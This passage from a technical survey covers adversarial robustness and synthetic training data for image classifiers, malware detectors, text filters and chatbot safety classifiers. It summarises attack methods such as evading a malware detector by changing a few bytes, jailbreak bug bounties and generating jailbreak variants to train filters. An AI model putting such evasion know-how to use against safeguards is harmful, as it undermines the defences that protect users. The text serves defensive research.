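If the score is 2 and cannot change by more than 4 per unit of distance, the network's answer stays the same up to a distance of 0.5. The other half of the formula ensures that the true label does not change within that distance either, so a real image that close to the generated one gets the right label.

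A classifier resists small attacks if its answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. This property may also help explain why generated images are more useful in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the same answer throughout a small region around each generated image, including for any real image in that region. However, most real photographs probably differ from every generated image by much more than the usual attack budgets allow, so this can be only part of the explanation.

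### Training sets designed to resist attack

Instead of hoping that generated images will help, Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, optimised the training images for robustness. They used kernel regression, which gives a direct formula for what an extremely wide network would learn from a given training set. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. Compute the classifier that the current training images would produce.
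2. Attack other images with PGD to fool this classifier.
3. Adjust the training images, and optionally their labels, so that the resulting classifier does better on the attacked images.

A new network can then learn from the finished set in the ordinary way. Tsilivis and colleagues also retested the "robust" training set from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas and colleagues had tried to keep only the patterns used by an adversarially trained network. The results are for a small CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 8/255:

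| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on optimised images | 72.10% | 67.03% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, on the "robust" set | 59.15% | 52.91% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 58.07% | 31.49% | 26.18% |

Neither designed training set provides any protection at this budget under AutoAttack, although both seem to work far better than adversarial training under PGD. The networks had become extremely confident about nearly every image, so their gradients vanished around the images they classified correctly, much as in defensive distillation. Training data can therefore make a test misleading even when the network itself has no unusual components.

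This finding weakens one argument by Ilyas and colleagues, who had reported that ordinary training on their dataset made a network somewhat robust. It does not affect their experiment with deliberately mislabelled images, because that experiment measured accuracy on unaltered photographs. Some robustness may remain at smaller perturbation budgets.

A more recent method has had better results, but against a less demanding set of attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models*, use a diffusion model to remove details that do not define the class, such as the angler holding a fish. They partly turn a training image into noise, find the directions in which a change would most alter the picture without altering its class, remove those components and turn the result back into an image. The classifier then learns to represent real images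 similarly to these simplified ones, and to arrange its internal activity like the diffusion model's. The simplified images amount to only 10% of the training set. The comparison includes versions without them:

| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, corruptions | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.4% | 76.1% | 15.6% | 45.9% |
| Diffusion model's activity on real images | 41.3% | 76.7% | 15.7% | 43.6% |
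| Same method with ordinary generated images | 43.7% | 76.6% | 20.8% | 45.6% |
| Full method with simplified images | 47.9% | 77.7% | 21.9% | 46.1% |

On CIFAR-10, more than half of the improvement came from imitating the diffusion model on real images alone. On ImageNet, this had almost no effect, and the improvement came from the generated images.

The figures are not comparable with RobustBench scores. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 33.4% accuracy under PGD, whereas such networks keep almost none at 8/255, so the attack must have been much weaker. Xu and colleagues found similar gains under three other attacks, but all four attacks use gradients. Given what Tsilivis and colleagues found, it would be valuable to check the results with an attack that does not need gradients.

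### Accidental corruption and the average case

Blur, noise and fog can also make a classifier fail, but they do not look for its weak points. Researchers therefore measure resistance to them as an average. With C for a set of corruptions,

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

An image that is still classified correctly after 99 of 100 possible changes scores 99% on this average but counts as a failure in robust accuracy.

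In high dimensions, the gap can be enormous. Suppose a linear classifier has d inputs, and an image lies at a distance r from its decision boundary. An attacker needs a change only slightly longer than r, pointed straight at the boundary. A random change of length ℓ points mostly in other directions and typically moves the image only ℓ/√d towards or away from the boundary. For 1% of random changes to flip the label, their length must be about

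$$\ell\approx\frac{r\sqrt d}{2.33}$$

because a normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. For a CIFAR-10 image with r = 0.2, this length is about 4.8. Random noise could shift each of the 3,072 numbers by a typical 22 steps out of 255 and still leave the label unchanged 99% of the time. The attacker could flip it by shifting each number by about one step.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a similar example with 2,500 dimensions, in which a linear classifier withstands random changes at least 15 times as long as the smallest successful attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries do not curve too sharply, and to attackers who can search only some randomly chosen directions. In the linear case, an attacker with m such directions typically needs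 a change of length r√(d/m), where r is the length of the smallest successful attack and d is the number of input dimensions. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, that is 5.5 times the minimum, still far shorter than a random change would have to be to succeed.

Good average results therefore do not imply worst-case robustness, and worst-case robustness implies good results only on the changes that the worst-case test covers. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel also withstands random noise within that limit, but it may fail on fog, which changes pixels by much more.

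Generated images can improve the average. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, swapped some of the real images in each pass over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet for generated ones from a pool of a million. They combined this with style transfer, which gives a picture the colours and textures of a painting, and with TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen simple change such as a rotation. The figures are average accuracies on corrupted test images:

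| Other changes to training images | CIFAR-100, real only | CIFAR-100, with generated | TinyImageNet, real only | TinyImageNet, with generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.84% | 51.96% | 24.61% | 33.74% |
| Style transfer | 62.27% | 63.69% | 34.82% | 39.23% |
| TrivialAugment | 65.87% | 67.10% | 39.40% | 45.57% |
| Both | 70.10% | 71.56% | 44.41% | 48.00% |

Generated images helped in every row, but on CIFAR-100 the other two methods helped much more. The gains on TinyImageNet are larger partly because its generator was trained on ImageNet. Each figure is the best of three runs, so differences of about a point are uncertain. With longer training and further changes to the images, the method reached 93.54% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ahead of the previous best method.

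Style transfer improved accuracy even though it worsened the generated images' FID, the usual measure of image quality. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on clean and corrupted images peaked when style transfer altered 40% to 50% of the generated images, which raised FID from 3.32 to between 9.55 and 13.06. Siedel and colleagues suggest that style transfer replaces unrealistic generated textures with arbitrary ones, so the network learns more from the shapes, which are realistic.

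Training on generated images alone has given mixed results. With style transfer, a TinyImageNet network trained only on generated images was almost as accurate as an ordinary one trained on real images, and it withstood corruption better. But Singh and colleagues found that, on average across ten corruptions of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet50 trained on real images was 53.0% accurate and one trained on generated images was 14.4% accurate. They suggest that real photographs already contain some noise and blur, which generated images lack.

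### Synthetic text and blind spots

Training a language model on synthetic text might make it rely more on its own shortcuts. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this with Llama-2-7B, an open language model. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A common shortcut is to answer "follows" if every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. This fails for "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". The HANS test set consists of sentence pairs that expose this shortcut and two related ones.

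Researchers trained one copy of a language model to write new examples in the style of MultiNLI, a general dataset for natural language inference. They then trained classifiers further on 18,020 to 73,080 of the generated examples, or on equally large samples of the original data. The classifiers had already been trained on anywhere from none to all of the roughly 392,000 original training examples.

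On the general test, synthetic examples helped classifiers with little prior training about as much as original ones did, provided there were enough synthetic examples. On HANS, original examples usually helped more or did less harm than synthetic ones. Zhang and Pavlick had predicted that general accuracy would rise while HANS accuracy fell, but this pattern appeared clearly at only one of the six starting points.

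Their count of word overlap suggests why. Among pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, complete overlap occurred in 3.9% of the synthetic examples and 1.6% of the original ones, but it was also more common in the other synthetic pairs. With equal numbers of each label, the shortcut of labelling overlapping pairs "follows" would be right for about 91% of them in the synthetic data and 90% in the original data, so it was hardly more reliable. When the experimenters selected synthetic examples in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict it fell towards zero.

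Synthetic examples can also correct a weakness that developers already know about. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), which introduced the HANS test, trained models on additional template-made examples like those in the test, and they did much better on it. Part of that gain could come from memorising the templates, so the experimenters also left some types of example out of training and tested the models on those. The paper also reports benefits beyond HANS, but all these tests use fixed sentences, whereas an attacker can keep rewording a sentence until the model fails.

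## Generated training data for malware detectors and text filters

An altered malicious program must still run and do its damage, and a reworded spam message must still contain its pitch, whereas an altered picture of a cat only has to look like a cat to a person. These requirements rule out many of the attacks that work on images. They also make adversarial training harder, because it needs many attacks, and a realistic attack on a malware detector can take thousands of times as long to generate as an unrealistic one.

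### Why programs differ from pixels

Many detectors first convert a program into a list of numbers, called features, such as which permissions an app requests or how often each byte value occurs. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the real programs. An attacker can easily convert between the two for images, because the features are the pixels. For software, an attacker may be able to compute features that the detector would label benign but not write a program that has them.

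The attacker therefore has to look for a series of changes T to the program z itself, such that

$$g\big(\varphi(T(z))\big)=\text{benign}$$

Here φ computes the features and g is the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on T:

- It uses only changes the attacker can actually make, such as adding code but not removing any.
- It preserves what the program does. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so attackers check this with tests.
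- The result looks plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The changes survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

One earlier attack added unused permissions to Android apps, which a defender can detect and ignore. Changes also have side effects, since code copied from a benign app brings all its features with it, including ones that don't help the attacker. Even so, Pierazzi and colleagues automated this kind of copying and evaded both a leading Android detector and a hardened version of it. Producing an altered app took a few minutes on average.

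Network traffic also has constraints, because some features determine others. Suppose a detector of botnets (networks of hijacked computers) uses total bytes, number of connections and bytes per connection. If a computer sends 1,000 bytes over 10 connections, the third feature must be 100. PGD treats the three features as independent and might lower only the third to 90, a combination that no real traffic could produce.

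Limiting the size of the change also makes little sense for malware. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, point out that people decide what a picture shows, so a large enough change to a picture also changes its label. Only a program's behaviour makes it malicious, so changes to a program have no such limit.

The number of bytes an attacker must change can still show how fragile a classifier is. Nasr and colleagues attacked Magika, a network that Gmail used to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment. They made it misclassify 90% of files by changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of the 1,536 bytes it reads from each file, while keeping the files valid. Google has since deployed a defended version, against which a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

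### Realistic and unrealistic attacks as training data

Defenders would save a lot of work if they could train on cheap attacks that ignore these constraints. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on three tasks:

- For text, the realistic attack, TextFooler, replaces important words with synonyms, so that "poorly executed comedy" becomes "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic one, DeepWordBug, changes letters and produces "pKorly". A proofreading program filtered out 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug sentences but only 7.3% of the TextFooler ones.
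- For botnet traffic, the realistic attack, FENCE, adjusts related features together. The unrealistic one is PGD.
- For Windows malware, the realistic attack, AIMED, alters the program file and runs the result on an isolated machine to check that it still works. The main unrealistic one is again PGD, which alters only the features.

The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack after three kinds of training:

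| Task | No attacks | Unrealistic attacks | Realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

Unrealistic attacks were as useful as realistic ones for botnets, less useful for text and almost useless for malware, but they would save the most time on malware. AIMED, a realistic attack, takes about 45 seconds per example, while PGD, an unrealistic one, takes 0.002 seconds. Generating the 1,500 examples used for retraining would therefore take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

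When Dyrmishi and colleagues increased the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000, accuracy under the AIMED attack stayed the same. Training the text classifiers for four times as long didn't help either. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. A fourfold increase is not enough to show that, but the results give no reason to expect improvement with more examples or longer training.

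To explain the differences between tasks, they compared the direction in which each attack moves an example and how far it moves it. With x for the original, x′ for the attacked version and x* for the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants, they measure distance as

$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{\|x'-x\|}{\|x^{*}-x\|}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack moved the example a distance equal to that between the original and the nearest real example of the other class. For malware, the average was 42.26 for AIMED and 0.02 for PGD, and the two attacks moved examples in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.39. Training on PGD examples therefore covered only a tiny region, which contained none of AIMED's programs. For botnets, the cosine similarity was between 0.88 and 0.97, and both attacks mostly changed the same feature, the number of bytes sent from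 port 443.

However, direction and distance do not explain the text results. DeepWordBug and TextFooler moved sentences about equally far, with a similarity of 0.89 and 0.92 on the two datasets measured, but training on DeepWordBug gave much less protection. Variety may explain the difference. For positive film reviews, the TextFooler sentences were 72% more spread out inside the network than the DeepWordBug ones, which clustered in a few places.

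The perfect botnet scores call for some caution because they come from a single gradient attack that depended heavily on one feature, and a different attack might do better. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. It scored 63.5% at telling botnet traffic from normal traffic, where guessing would score 50%.

The malware comparison also has a weakness. PGD needs a gradient, and the detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that has none, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a separate neural network. They also tried MoEvA2, which searches without gradients and can preserve known relations between features. Training on its examples left accuracy at 75.75%, so the neural network being a poor substitute for the detector is probably not the main reason that unrealistic examples failed.

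### Training on altered programs

In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues had more success with unrealistic changes. Their detectors were neural networks that read a program's bytes directly. One of their training methods, Greedy, overwrites the bytes that most affect the network's output, even if the program would no longer run. It gave some protection against all three realistic attacks they tested.

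The results may differ because of how the models were trained. Lucas and colleagues kept generating new attacks against the latest version of the network, as adversarial training does for images, whereas Dyrmishi and colleagues generated their malware examples once and then retrained. Greedy also changes the same bytes as the realistic attacks, so its examples may be more similar to theirs.

Training on realistic attacks worked better. Training against an attack that moves blocks of code and connects them with jumps cut its success rate from 90% to 5%. Success rates also fell from 26% to 6% for an attack that replaces instructions with equivalent ones, and from 84% to 30% for an attack that changes parts of the file that never run. Lucas and colleagues trained on weaker, faster versions of the attacks, so defenders may not need the full attacks to benefit.

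Training on random changes of the same kinds, not aimed at fooling the network, gave no protection. This matches the earlier results for ordinary training on images.

Adversarial training required a lot of computation even with the faster attacks. A single attack took between 30 seconds and a few hours, and Lucas and colleagues needed more than 140 parallel workers on 13 servers to cut one pass of training from several months to between one and ten days.

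In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether the variety of the generated attacks matters. They compared two attacks on Android malware detectors. Both insert pieces of code from benign apps and could choose from the same collection of pieces, so only their strategies differed. APG is greedy and deterministic, and tends to reuse the same few pieces. REPLICANT uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for successful attempts, and it tries many different sequences while it learns.

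McFadden and colleagues trained seven detectors against each attack for 15 rounds and then attacked them with full knowledge of the detector. The table gives average attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender:

| Attack used in training | Success of REPLICANT | Success of APG |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| APG | 62.4% | 35.6% |

On average, detectors trained against REPLICANT resisted APG better than detectors trained against APG did. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of REPLICANT's examples, but REPLICANT is also the stronger attack, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variety. APG still succeeded 51.2% of the time against one of the detectors trained on REPLICANT's attacks.

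Training against REPLICANT or APG made ordinary detection somewhat worse. In the first month of testing, the average F1 score (which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct) fell from 80.4 to 74.8 with REPLICANT and to 77.3 with APG.

### Attacks absent from training

In the comparison between REPLICANT and APG, the attacker that a detector had not been trained against still used pieces of code from the detector's training. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors using only half of the collection, then gradually gave the attacker more of it. As REPLICANT went from having the same half as the defender to having the full collection, its success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3% against detectors trained on its own attacks, and from 49.5% to 96.1% against detectors trained on APG's. The protection therefore extended to a new way of choosing among known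 changes, but mostly disappeared when the attacker could make new changes.

Lucas and colleagues found more protection against unfamiliar attacks, whose success fell by 65% in the best case. The most reliable approach, however, was to include every attack in training. A network trained on three kinds of attack resisted each of them almost as well as the best network for that kind.

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found no transfer between two very different attacks. Their Windows detector converts each program into an image, and a network trained partly on older malware adapts each month to 500 recent files. The PGD attack changed the image's pixels, while the MalGuise attack changed the program itself. PGD evaded the undefended detector every time and MalGuise about 13% of the time.

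Training detectors against PGD cut PGD's success rate to as little as 3.2%, and training them against MalGuise cut MalGuise's to between 3% and 5%. But detectors trained against MalGuise still failed against PGD every time, and training against PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise. At false-alarm rates of 1% and 2%, most detectors trained against PGD did no better against MalGuise than the undefended detector, and some did worse.

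The second failure matters more in practice because PGD's altered images may not correspond to any program a criminal could send. A defender who used PGD because it is quick and standard could report a large gain in robustness without stopping more real malware.

Training on more generated attacks was not always worthwhile either. Li and colleagues trained one version of the detector on MalGuise attacks made only from the recent malware. MalGuise then succeeded about 5% of the time, detection of unaltered malware stayed within four percentage points of the original, and the monthly update took 0.76 hours instead of 0.24. Adding attacks made from the older malware reduced MalGuise's success rate to about 3%, but the update took 18.4 hours and detection of unaltered malware was 32 to 44 percentage points lower.

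A detector retrained on generated malware may recognise those examples but miss new ones if the attacker also retrains. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) reports this result for a GAN that learns to disguise malware. After repeated retraining on the GAN's examples, five kinds of detector caught 100% of them. The attacker then retrained the generator against the updated detectors, and four of the five caught less than 1% of the new examples, while the fifth caught 14.7%.

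The same test with two other generators gave less extreme results. After retraining, one of them still got nothing past two of the detectors, but it evaded the other three most of the time. How long a defence lasts therefore depends on the attacker's generator as well as the training data.

Even without deliberate attacks, detectors become outdated as both malware and ordinary software change. McFadden and colleagues followed their Android detectors over three years. The first column below is a summary of F1 scores over that period, and the second is REPLICANT's summarised success rate:

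| Detector | Ordinary detection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Updates that also include attacked apps | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates improved detection but gradually removed some of the robustness. Including attacked apps in each update preserved most of the improvement in detection and most of the robustness. However, the attacker in this test never adapted to the new detectors. When McFadden and colleagues trained REPLICANT against the hardened detectors, it succeeded 9.9% of the time, so the success rates of 0.1% and 0.6% are probably too optimistic.

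### Synthetic malware that is not a program

At the start of a malware campaign, a defender may have only a few samples to learn from. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, avoids the difficulty of generating working programs by generating only the 128 numbers that represent a program inside a detector. The method takes benign files that are near the decision boundary or at the edge of the benign region and moves their internal representations in the directions that best distinguish the new malware family. It labels the results as malware and retrains the detector's final layer with the loss

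$$L=L_{\text{real}}+\lambda L_{\text{synthetic}}$$

Rullo sets λ to 2, which gives the synthetic examples extra weight. The detector doesn't need to read a program file for these examples, so nobody has to check that they would run.

Rullo simulated new campaigns by training a detector on only five samples of one malware family, along with many samples of other families, and testing it on that family's ten most recent samples. Across 57 families, the detector caught 510 of 570 test samples. Rullo then added 50 synthetic examples for each of the 23 families with missed samples, and the total caught rose to 558. Adding 500 per family instead of 50 gave about the same results.

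Attacks on real program files gave similar evidence about quantity. For one family, the detector originally caught one of the ten test samples. Training on five examples from one attack raised this to ten, while training on 49 examples from another raised it to four. Rullo found that the detector represented the 49 examples similarly, and concluded that variety matters more than quantity. But because the two sets came from different attacks, one may also have resembled the test samples more closely.

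Phantomware also increased the false-alarm rate from under 1% of benign files to between 1% and 8%. A detector that labels more files as malicious will catch more malware whatever its training data. A comparison at the same false-alarm rate would show how much the synthetic examples contributed.

The retrained detectors caught 1,886 of 1,961 programs (96%) that an attacker had altered to fool the original detector. The attacker did not adapt these programs to the retrained detectors. An attacker who could query the new detector would be a harder test, because Phantomware only moves the decision boundary, and altered programs could still cross it.

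### Rewording text

A text classifier faces attackers who can choose among many wordings with the same meaning. In the experiments of Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on synonym replacements did carry over to an attack the classifier had not met, called PWWS. PWWS also replaces words with synonyms but chooses the words and their order differently:

| Task | No attacks in training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on TextFooler |
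|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
| News topics | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |

These are accuracies under PWWS. Training on TextFooler examples raised them about as much as it raised accuracy under TextFooler, and clean accuracy changed by at most about three points. But PWWS still fooled the best classifier in each row more than half the time. The two attacks are closely related, and the experiment did not test attacks that rewrite whole sentences.

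Realistic training data for text filters can be generated in a practical amount of time. TextFooler takes 0.7 seconds per example and DeepWordBug 0.15 seconds, so attacking 10,000 sentences once would take about two hours with TextFooler and 25 minutes with DeepWordBug. A defender has to generate attacks on a whole training set, usually several times, while a spammer may need only one message that works. Even a modest amount of time per attack is therefore a greater burden for the defender, unless each failed attempt also has consequences for the spammer.

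The text results come from one language model, DistilBERT, and may not hold for larger ones. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns against generalizing from experiments with only a few model sizes and a fixed amount of computing. A larger model, a longer attack or more adversarial training could each drastically change the attack's success rate. A proper comparison of attack and defense needs to measure how much each gains from additional computing, which a single accuracy figure cannot show.

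### Filters that guard chatbots

Some companies place classifiers around a chatbot to block dangerous requests and answers. An attempt to get past the chatbot's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and it becomes an evasion attack when such a classifier stands in the way. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how the AI company Anthropic trained filters of this kind on synthetic data:

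1. Developers write a "constitution", a set of rules in plain language that lists forbidden and permitted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without the usual safety training writes questions in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any answers that turned out to be refusals.
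3. Further programs translate and rephrase these examples, change the instructions that accompany them, and combine them with known styles of jailbreak.
4. A language model also writes new jailbreaks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. The training set also includes a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests and answers.

Translating and rephrasing a text produces versions with the same meaning, and the classifier learns to give them all the same label. These versions play a role similar to that of the images allowed by a perturbation budget, but they are only samples and may not include the worst case for the current classifier.

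The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry and everyday conversation could learn to block all chemistry. Including harmless chemistry in the training data teaches it to tell the two kinds apart. If the threat changes, developers can edit the rules and generate new training data without first collecting real examples.

One classifier checks requests and another checks answers. After each small piece of text, the second classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it can stop the chatbot partway through. Users can therefore still see an answer as the chatbot writes it.

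Anthropic first tested a strict prototype with outside testers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would work on nearly all dangerous requests in a field. Testers could earn up to $15,000 and were given ten forbidden questions to get answered. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The prototype also refused far more requests than later versions.

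Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of the training data, the chatbot refused more than 95% of attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the chatbot by 23.7%.

These results are much better than those for the small text classifiers, but the tests measure different things. TextFooler keeps changing each sentence until the classifier fails or the attack runs out of options, whereas the 95% figure is an average over a collection of attempts. That figure also comes from comparing a chatbot with filters to one without, so it does not show how much the variety of the synthetic data contributed. Testers who adapt to such filters have still gotten past them.

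Constitutional Classifiers are meant to cover many attacks in advance. *Rapid Response* (2024) proposes waiting until a new jailbreak appears, generating many variants of the few observed examples, and quickly training the filter on them. This greatly reduced the success of both similar and unfamiliar attacks, with only a modest increase in refusals of harmless requests. The generated variants were important for blocking new attempts, since a classifier can learn little from a few examples about what an attacker might change next.

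Defending against a fixed set of unfamiliar attacks is still easier than defending against an attacker who studies the updated filter, as the results with the retrained malware generator showed. With rapid response, new attacks will still succeed for a while, and the aim is to shorten that period. This depends on noticing new jailbreaks soon after they first work, because a filter cannot be trained on variants of an attack that nobody has seen.
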